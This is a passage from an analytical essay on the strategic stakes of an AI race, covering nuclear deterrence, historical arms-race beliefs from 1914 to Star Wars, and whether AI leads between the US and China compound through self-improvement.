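Pimpale's evidence from industry also falls short of showing a tenfold drop in costs. At two rocket companies, research and development plus administration account for about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production. Pimpale has some reason to expect production savings, since components such as satellite star trackers can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars'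 worth of parts. Even so, rocket costs are limited evidence about the cost of a whole system for finding and destroying nuclear forces.

China's arsenal makes the problem more serious because it is smaller, with hundreds of nuclear warheads where the United States and Russia each have thousands, so an attacker would have fewer targets to find. Fearon treats a first strike and a defence as alternatives, but a country could combine an imperfect strike with an imperfect defence. Suppose that a strike destroys 95 per cent of a rival's warheads and a shield stops 80 per cent of the rest. If the rival had 3,000 warheads, 150 would survive the strike and 30 would get through the shield. If it had 300, 15 would survive and three would get through.

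Three nuclear explosions in American cities would still be a catastrophe, and few leaders would risk it. They might reason differently if they thought a nuclear war was about to begin anyway. China's present arsenal therefore gives it less protection than Fearon's general argument might suggest. But China can respond by building more weapons, and its submarines generally stay near home, where it can protect them more easily.

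A defender with good countermeasures in principle could still be too slow to adopt them if sensing technology advanced quickly. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), presents a hypothetical in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. The United States is planning a fleet of twelve Columbia-class submarines. In this scenario, before the last one went on its first patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life.

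Winter-Levy points out that filling the oceans with sensors or building a vast missile shield would alert other states. A sudden improvement in how AI interprets data that a country already collects might not alert them. Most of Pimpale's projects would be visible to rivals. Even after a secret breakthrough in interpretation, the leader would still need enough weapons in place to exploit it and enough confidence in an untested system to try.

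### Whether anyone can set limits on a superintelligence

One objection is that obstacles that would stop people might not stop a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also reject the idea that a threat is improbable because it is hard to imagine. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger.

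Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone proposes that AI could hack a nuclear command system. Fearon replies that the system could be isolated, and the other person then says that AI could brainwash the people inside it. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, it can overcome any defence, and no policy can protect anyone.

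He adds that such assumptions would not justify a race, because no government, including one's own, could be trusted with godlike power. The only rational policy, he argues, would be to destroy all such research everywhere. Katzke and Futerman could accept much of that reply, since they also doubt that winning would be safe. The assumptions could still be true, though his reply shows that they give little help in choosing a policy.

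Fearon's argument from limits on information is stronger. Intelligence helps to interpret evidence but cannot make up for evidence that doesn't exist. Even a superintelligence cannot foresee which of two plans a general will choose if he decides by tossing a coin in private. It would also struggle to predict next week's lottery numbers, or whether a war in two years would turn nuclear, because it couldn't collect enough information about everything that would affect the outcome.

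A superintelligence could still gather more evidence, for example by designing better sensors or persuading officials to reveal secrets. The limits therefore best protect a state that keeps hiding, randomising and changing its arrangements. They make a guaranteed first strike look very unlikely, but can't give a precise probability. A cautious government might want to reduce even a small chance of losing its deterrent, so Fearon's argument lowers the value of racing, but not to zero.

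### When deterrence weakens but survives

AI might help a country destroy many more of its rival's weapons, but not all of them. Strategists disagree about how much this would matter. Winter-Levy says that most academics see little value in being able to destroy 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities would be far better than losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable.

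If the second view is right, AI would change the bidding in Fearon's auction. A government that expected to lose two cities might accept more risk in a crisis than one that expected to lose twenty. AI could therefore shift the outcome of a dispute, such as one over Taiwan, even if neither side could disarm the other. The weaker side would not have to give way, particularly if it cared more about the dispute, but it would have good reason to restore the old balance.

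Fearon expects states to do so by changing their forces, and he accepts that an arms race would follow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly concludes that constant innovation could probably preserve the United States' ability to retaliate, but might provoke a destabilising race. Mother Jones (2006) reported that Lieber and Press also expected growing American superiority to lead to a "prolonged, and intense nuclear arms race".

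Measures that protect a deterrent can make accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy lists driving mobile launchers faster, sending fewer signals to nuclear forces, and letting lower-ranking officers authorise a launch. Pimpale expects worried governments to rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

Fearon thinks that a leader who believed a first strike had become more promising would probably still not order one in peacetime, because the risks would be too great and the political gains too small. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. That fear can create pressure to strike first, and so make the security dilemma more severe, even when neither side could actually disarm the other.

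### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A nuclear deterrent is least useful in disputes that don't threaten a state's survival. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize or defend disputed territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could protect its conventional missiles by moving and hiding them, as it does with its nuclear missiles, if it had time to adapt.

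Fearon guesses that AI will eventually favour defenders in conventional war, because attacking troops have to cross open ground while drones and sensors watch them. Cyberattacks could also discourage aggression, because neither side could be sure that a complicated operation would work if its systems might be compromised. But a country that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own would have a large advantage, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic.

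Coercion also has limits against a nuclear power, but they depend on what the coercer wants, since a threat to overthrow a government invites a nuclear response and a trade dispute does not. Winter-Levy notes that countries have had little success using sanctions, cyberattacks or propaganda to force concessions from nuclear powers on important matters. A Chinese leader might still worry about the kind of subversion Amodei proposes, because it could gradually weaken the Communist Party without giving it a clear occasion to threaten retaliation. Fearon expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division than obedience, but that would not reassure a government that depends on controlling information.

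Countries without nuclear weapons are much more exposed. For them, relative military and economic strength still matters as it did before 1945, so a large lead in AI could decide a war or force a surrender. Some have a nuclear ally, but defending them would put the ally's own cities at risk, and the ally may accept less risk for them than it would for its own survival. A leading country could dominate many of these states without being able to find nuclear-armed submarines. Their obvious response would be to acquire nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks AI might make easier.

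## The case that belief drives the race even when it is wrong

If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that comes second in the race to AGI will keep its independence. But this would calm the race only if governments believed it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how soon it arrives or what happens when it does. Some historical evidence supports him, although governments have also used false beliefs to justify weapons they wanted anyway.

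### Why a weak belief can be enough

Mueller writes that for an AI race to cause a war, AI or the competition over it must first give leaders a new motive for using force, such as insecurity or a sense of invincibility. Leaders must then decide that using force is better than living with the situation. Both steps depend on what leaders expect. Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

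Even a weak belief in a decisive advantage can affect the decision to race. In an earlier example using RAND's model, arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 60, and a country prefers caution if its rival is cautious. Suppose its leaders are 90 per cent sure that Fearon is right, but see a 10 per cent chance that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which would make arriving second worth −100. The expected value of arriving second falls to 44, so the prize gap rises from 40 to 56. That exceeds the threshold of 50, so the country now races whatever its rival does. With these numbers, it does so whenever its leaders put the chance of a decisive advantage above about 6 per cent.

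But a race need not lead to war. Mueller points out that hostility between states is common but war is rare, and that leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky.

There is some evidence that people who believe in a first-mover advantage recommend bolder action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give such an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. But participants who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage.

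### Whether uncertainty or speed is the greater danger

If leaders act on what they believe, it matters whether they have the time and information to correct their mistakes. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when governments expect a powerful technology but can't tell how close their rivals are to building it. States then assume the worst, and may decide to strike before a rival becomes stronger. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The period before AGI could also be long, since she thinks full AGI may be 15 to 30 years away.

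Kreps concludes that faster progress might be safer if rivals could observe it. Governments and companies could keep their models secret but publish test results and reveal how much computing power they use. Once AGI arrived, it might also help leaders understand each other, for example by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sees speed as the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Companies already cut corners to keep up with competitors. They sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but now they typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Brundage argues that the superpowers needed years of diplomacy, military contacts and strategic thinking to reach a fairly stable balance during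 the Cold War. AI could change the balance in weeks or months, so a government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike before it had good information.

The dispute depends partly on how much more dangerous each year of a fast race would be. If a slow transition takes 20 years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. A five-year transition would then be safer only if its annual risk stayed below about 4 per cent. Openness might keep the risk that low, but Kreps acknowledges that it creates a prisoner's dilemma, because an open state could fall behind a secretive one. Her case for speed therefore depends on whether states can be expected to be open, and a closer race would make secrecy more tempting.

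Uncertainty can also restrain states. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at about the same time, and think that doubt about the size and duration of any lead would discourage the leading state from attempting anything dramatic. But a state that is behind might respond to the same doubt by assuming that the lead is large and permanent.

Five earlier competitions help to test these arguments. Leaders' statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a government that wants more weapons has good reason to exaggerate the enemy's arsenal. Leaders' actions when their beliefs changed or proved wrong reveal more.

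### The belief in quick victory before 1914

Before the First World War, many European soldiers and politicians believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that defenders actually had the advantage. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened them, as the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had already shown.

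The French general Ferdinand Foch thought he could prove mathematically that faster guns helped the attack. He imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000, with everyone firing once a minute. The attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone could fire ten times a minute, that margin would grow to 10,000.

His calculation ignored that men crossing open ground are easier to hit than men in trenches. Suppose that 1 per cent of the attackers' bullets hit someone and 5 per cent of the defenders' do. At one shot a minute, the attackers hit 20 men while the defenders hit 50. At ten shots a minute, the totals are 200 and 500, so faster guns increase the defenders' margin.

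Leaders also misjudged politics. Many Germans expected other countries to side with a powerful state instead of uniting against it. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Germany's growing strength would persuade Britain to give up its attachment to the balance of power. During the July 1914 crisis, the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, counted on reaching an understanding with Belgium once its government saw how serious the situation was.

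Every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Van Evera identifies five dangers that arise when attack is strong, all of which could also follow from a mistaken belief that it is:

- States expand to make themselves safer, and tighter alliances spread local conflicts.
- Mobilising or attacking first brings a larger advantage.
- Small changes in military strength open "windows" in which a state feels it must act before the balance turns against it.
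- Attempts to present a rival with an accomplished fact provoke stronger and faster reactions.
- Governments become more secretive, because losing information to an enemy is more dangerous.

The main challenge to this account comes from Lieber (2007), who argues in *The New History of World War I* from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would probably be long and bloody. In his view, they had no bold plan for a quick victory, and their reason for attacking was not fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, the country most responsible for the war was not acting on the belief that Van Evera blames.

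Lieber's argument still leaves a role for belief. German generals also feared that Russia's rearmament programme, due to finish around 1917, would soon make it too strong to fight. A government could start even a long war because it expected a later one to be worse. His argument also does less to explain why France and Britain glorified the attack. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the debate in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*.

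The political scientist Jack Snyder had offered a different explanation in the 1980s, tracing the offensive plans of France, Germany and Russia partly to the interests of their armies. He argued that an offensive strategy brought officers prestige, larger budgets and more freedom from civilian control. If so, the belief could have been a convenient justification for generals and a real cause of fear for the civilians who trusted them. That seems more plausible than a whole government being either deceived or deceiving. It also fits recent historical work, reviewed in *What can international relations theory learn* (Lebow, 2014), which shows that leaders exaggerated both the constraints on themselves and the freedom of their rivals.

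### The American race against a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. But fear alone did not produce a crash programme. The American government's new uranium committee began with $6,000 for materials. Funding grew after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion.

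Germany was not close to a bomb. By mid-1942, its officials had decided that one could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they supported only modest research. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), Thomas Powers argued that the physicist Werner Heisenberg deliberately held the project back, but most historians attribute the failure more to technical mistakes, limited resources and the expectation of a short war.

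In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left Los Alamos because the original reason for the work had disappeared. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

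Fear of Germany therefore does much to explain why the project began, but not why it continued. By late 1944 the United States had built most of the factories and was still fighting Japan, and some of its officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), Gar Alperovitz argued that a wish to impress Moscow influenced the decision to bomb Japan, whereas many other historians think the main aim was to end the war quickly. On either account, the project no longer depended on fear of Germany.

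The project was meant to beat Germany, which was barely competing, but it also helped start a race with the Soviet Union, a stronger rival. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

### The American nuclear monopoly

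From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some American officials expected this lead to last and to bring political influence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to catch up. In July 1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb was 1953. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the monopoly would make Moscow easier to deal with.

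The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the West. When foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked that U.S. Secretary of State James Byrnes might have an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

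The lead was also smaller in practice than it sounded. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and could not be sure these would defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. A few Americans called for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but the government never adopted the idea.

Historians disagree about how much the American nuclear monopoly restrained Stalin. Some credit it with keeping the Soviet army out of Western Europe, although there is little evidence that he planned to invade. David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because its leaders feared looking weak. The monopoly may therefore have made diplomacy harder for the United States.

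Its clearest effect was on the Soviet bomb programme. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small wartime project into a national priority. He was responding to a weapon that existed, so this case shows less about false beliefs than about what a rival will do to escape a real disadvantage. Given how he thought about power, Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, but the American monopoly made it urgent.

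Advocates of an American lead in AI could reply that the United States never tried to exploit its nuclear monopoly fully, and that superintelligence might be much more powerful than a few dozen bombs. The nuclear case doesn't disprove either point, but it does show that even an undisputed lead in a destructive weapon may give a country little control over a determined rival, and that the country can badly misjudge how long its lead will last.

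### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were producing rockets like sausages, and many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Estimates of how many the Soviets would have in 1961 changed greatly as that year approached.

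| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop | 1,000 |
| February 1960 | American intelligence | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | American intelligence | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | American intelligence | 10–25 |
| Later evidence | Historians | About 4 at the main operational base |

Better evidence, especially photographs from the first American spy satellites, lowered the estimates. Until then, analysts tended to reach conclusions that suited their employers. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles on land, gave the highest estimates, while the Navy thought the Soviet force was tiny.

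John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration still expanded its missile programmes. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles.

In 1967 McNamara said that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He had reason to prefer this explanation, because it made the build-up sound like an honest mistake. But his department settled on the final number of Minuteman missiles after the September 1961 estimate, and by several accounts he chose 1,000 partly because Congress would not have accepted fewer. The false belief probably helped start the build-up, which then continued because the Air Force, Congress and the missile companies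 all wanted it. Historians also disagree about how much Kennedy believed in the missile gap and how much he used it to win votes.

This case offers some support for Kreps, since better information corrected a dangerous mistake. But the information came from satellites, not from either side developing missiles faster. Transparency can also alarm the country that turns out to be behind, even if it calms the one that is ahead. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts as false. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for being behind, although he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion.

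Khrushchev's boasts also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles. Mueller advises the country leading in AI not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military when its rival is already nervous. But he thinks the American government would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies have a much louder voice than it does and attract investment by making the technology sound as powerful as possible.

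### Missile defence from the ABM Treaty to Star Wars

During the 1960s both superpowers worked on missile defences. When McNamara argued in 1967 that such defences would only make each side build more missiles, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that offensive weapons were the immoral ones. By 1972 the two governments had agreed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites and later to one. The United States opened its site in 1975 and shut it down within months.

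Doubt that missile shields would work helped make the treaty possible, since an attacker could cheaply overwhelm them by adding warheads. The systems were also expensive and unpopular with many American voters, and Soviet leaders worried that the United States, with its superior technology, would win a race to build them. Moscow may therefore have signed more because it feared an American shield might work than because it thought no shield would.

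The treaty stopped a race to build missile defenses, but each side still added thousands of nuclear warheads to its missiles over the following decade. If doubt had been enough to calm the rivalry, the treaty should have slowed this build-up more than it did. Both governments had other reasons to want more weapons, including to hit each other's missile silos.

In March 1983, President Reagan revived hope of a defence against nuclear weapons when he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". He wanted a shield that would make these weapons "impotent and obsolete", but the technology did not exist. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least a decade of research to tell whether lasers and particle beams would make effective defences.

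The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country, a fear that fits Jervis's argument that a shield over cities can be an offensive weapon. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down because Reagan would not confine the programme to the laboratory. Reagan offered to share the shield when it was ready, but Gorbachev doubted the offer because the United States wouldn't even share its milking machines.

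A dispute over a missile shield that nobody knew how to build had blocked an agreement that both leaders wanted. A few months later, Gorbachev stopped making limits on the programme a condition for removing medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty banning them. Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, had argued that fairly cheap countermeasures would defeat an American shield. Greater confidence in those countermeasures probably helped change Gorbachev's position, but so did his desire to end the confrontation and spend less on weapons.

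Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that the missile-defence programme had made arms control harder, although some people credit it with bankrupting the Soviet Union or frightening it into making peace. The Soviet Union avoided copying the programme and put its effort into missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could defeat a shield.

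Belief caused the American programme more clearly here than in the missile gap, because Reagan sincerely disliked relying on nuclear retaliation and his proposal surprised much of his own government. Others then saw it as a bargaining chip or a way to put pressure on the Soviet economy. Soviet weapons designers could cite the American threat to seek money for their own projects.

### What the cases leave open

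These cases don't show how often a false belief leads to a race. They are famous because governments took the false beliefs seriously, whereas leaders who ignored an exaggerated claim about a new weapon would have left historians much less to study. A wider sample might also include beliefs with mixed effects. In the 1930s, British leaders greatly overestimated the damage bombers could do to cities, which encouraged them both to rearm and to make concessions to Hitler.

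The five cases are also not independent. Four of them involve the United States and nuclear weapons, and each of those four influenced the next. All five took place among states that already had reasons to distrust each other, so nobody can say how intense the competition would have been without the belief in a decisive advantage. And because none of the technologies gave anyone lasting dominance, the cases provide no evidence about what happens when that belief is true.

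Van Evera's broader study, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), avoids some of these problems. He tested his theory on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China, and concluded that war is more likely when conquest is easy. But he studied the outbreak of war, and a belief that makes attack seem attractive may work differently from one that makes a government hurry to develop a technology.

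AI also lacks the kind of test that eventually corrected beliefs about nuclear weapons. The explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 proved that the American bomb worked. Four years later, an American aircraft detected radioactive debris within days of the first Soviet test, and by 1961 satellites could photograph missile bases. Kreps points out that progress in AI lies mainly in data, private code and computing clusters, which are much harder for outsiders to assess.

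The race may have no finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes the idea that the first country to produce a distinct AGI system will win, and describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. This argument would be hard to prove to someone who disagreed, because if a new model gave its owner no military dominance, a believer could say that the next one would. If there is no finish line, there is also less reason to share Kreps's hope that faster progress would shorten the period of uncertainty, since AI might keep improving without everyone ever agreeing that AGI had arrived.

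Missile defence is the closest parallel, because nobody could test a shield against a full-scale attack. Supporters could always hope that better technology would solve the remaining problems, and rivals had to consider that it might. In 2002, almost two decades after Reagan's speech, the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build new missile defences. It said they were meant to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea, but Russia continued to develop weapons that could get past them.

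## Whether an early lead would last

General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to match the American atomic bomb, but it took four. People who argue about AI are also forecasting how long rivals would take to catch up. The first country would have only a short lead if rivals could copy each advance within months, though it might still make a lot of money. But if each advance helps to produce the next one, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it.

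*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, simulates a leading and a following economy. Better AI lets the leader use AI more widely, learn from that use how to improve the technology, and buy more chips with the profits. Copying and slow investment counteract this feedback. Two patterns recur across thousands of combinations of assumptions: the follower catches up, or the lead compounds until it is overwhelming. An intelligence explosion is enough to produce the second pattern, but ordinary economic feedback can also produce it. Whether a lead is growing is therefore more informative than its size at one moment.

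### How far behind the followers are

Most public measurements compare closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading closed models are American and most of the leading open ones are Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. Researchers take an open model's score, find the first closed model to match it, and count the months between the two releases.

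In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the lag had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many tests, compared with its earlier figure of three months. The gap in May was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. The lag in months and the gap in points can disagree because the best models improve in jumps, and a recent jump increases the gap more than the lag.

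*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, looked only at cyberattacks and estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It did worse on long simulated attacks. One of these has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with a model almost seven months older.

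| Measurement | Date | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Many kinds of task | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | July 2026 | Separate cyber skills | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks | July 2026 | Long cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
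| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. They don't show that the gap has widened since July, because the tests differ. AISI's figures suggest that the gap had been narrowing from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warns that its July result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat them.

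CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the American frontier. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, plots both countries' models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points ahead would solve about 91 per cent of them. The US government later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the results fit the pattern of Chinese models improving steadily but remaining behind.

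These numbers may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could arise because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may run the open models badly.

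### Why a gap between models is not a gap in power

A comparison of release dates omits models that companies have not made public. A developer may use a model for its own research for months before selling it, and the version it gives to a government may lack the safeguards that limit the public one. Chinese developers can hold models back too, so the actual gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between public releases.

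The number of copies of a model that a country can run also matters. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one full run of a simulated attack costs $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. An attacker with a fixed budget could run the weaker model about 70 times as often. That might make up for a lower success rate against thousands of badly protected companies, but probably not against one well-defended military network. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about anything but cyber skills.

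A lag in months measures how long the follower took to reach the leader's old position. It is a good guide to how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position only if progress continues at a similar pace.

### What happens to a lead when progress speeds up

If one country is four months ahead of another and both continue at today's pace, the lead is worth four months of progress. Suppose the leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to make progress ten times as fast, and the follower reaches the same point four months later. During those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would in forty months at today's pace. The table shows the gap in months of progress at today's pace, first if progress can continue indefinitely and then if it hits a ceiling thirty months' worth beyond the point where it sped up.

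| Months since the leader sped up | Gap with no ceiling | Gap with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 6 | 40 | 10 |
| 7 | 40 | 0 |

With no ceiling, the follower never makes up the progress it lost, though it is never more than four months behind in time. A measurement like AISI's would show a four-month lag throughout, even though the amount of progress in those four months had grown tenfold. With a ceiling, the leader has a large advantage for a few months and then none, so it would have to use the advantage quickly. If the follower never managed to speed up, perhaps for lack of chips, the gap would grow by nine months' worth of progress every month.

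The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same tenfold figure in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year, which could be dangerous even if growth never accelerated further. He also thinks self-improvement would make a winner-take-all contest more likely, because it would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind.

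Ord focuses mainly on what he calls generation time, the time an AI system takes to produce an improvement that then helps with the next one. He discusses a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computers double in speed after two years and, since they now do the research themselves, double again after one year, then after six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when speed becomes infinite in the model. Ord proves that a process made of separate steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. He thinks this is highly unlikely for AI, because some improvements take months of training and others require new chipmaking equipment that takes decades to develop.

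Long generation times would prevent the most extreme explosion but would not protect the follower. If every doubling in Solomonoff's model had to take at least a month, the doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then a month each. A country four months ahead would at first have computers 12 per cent faster than its rival's. Once each doubling took a month, the same lead would make them 16 times as fast.

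Ord expects the process to level off eventually, as it runs into limits on data, hardware or methods. Whether a follower could then catch up depends on the limit. Physical limits on computing apply to everyone, so a follower could eventually reach the same level. But if progress stalls because of a weakness in the AI that began the process, two countries that started with different systems could stall at different levels, and the gap might last.

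### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that the company's average engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

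Writing code is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast. If coding took up half of a project and became eight times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.8 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the time it takes by 90 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if companies added no more researchers or chips. In the version they try to measure, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

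- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put it at about 1, because both seem to have tripled each year.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's index, which makes this quantity 6.5.
- The effect of more capable AI on research effort, per point on the index. Nobody has measured it well.

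The last quantity, the productivity gain per point, must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain from two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think they are probably exaggerating. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the staff about nine times as productive.

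They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. They cite one estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their rough estimate of 9. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is rising that quickly, each unit of effort is producing less progress and the threshold is higher.

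An acceleration might also stay limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely to begin in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the messier work that much of the economy depends on. A country could then be far ahead in software and only slightly ahead in everything else. The lead in software might still frighten a rival worried about cyberattacks.

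### How followers catch up

A rival can close a lead by stealing the technology. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy, but the Soviet Union still spent years finding uranium and building reactors. A rival that copies an AI model gets the finished product, and can also use it to do research if the model is capable of that.

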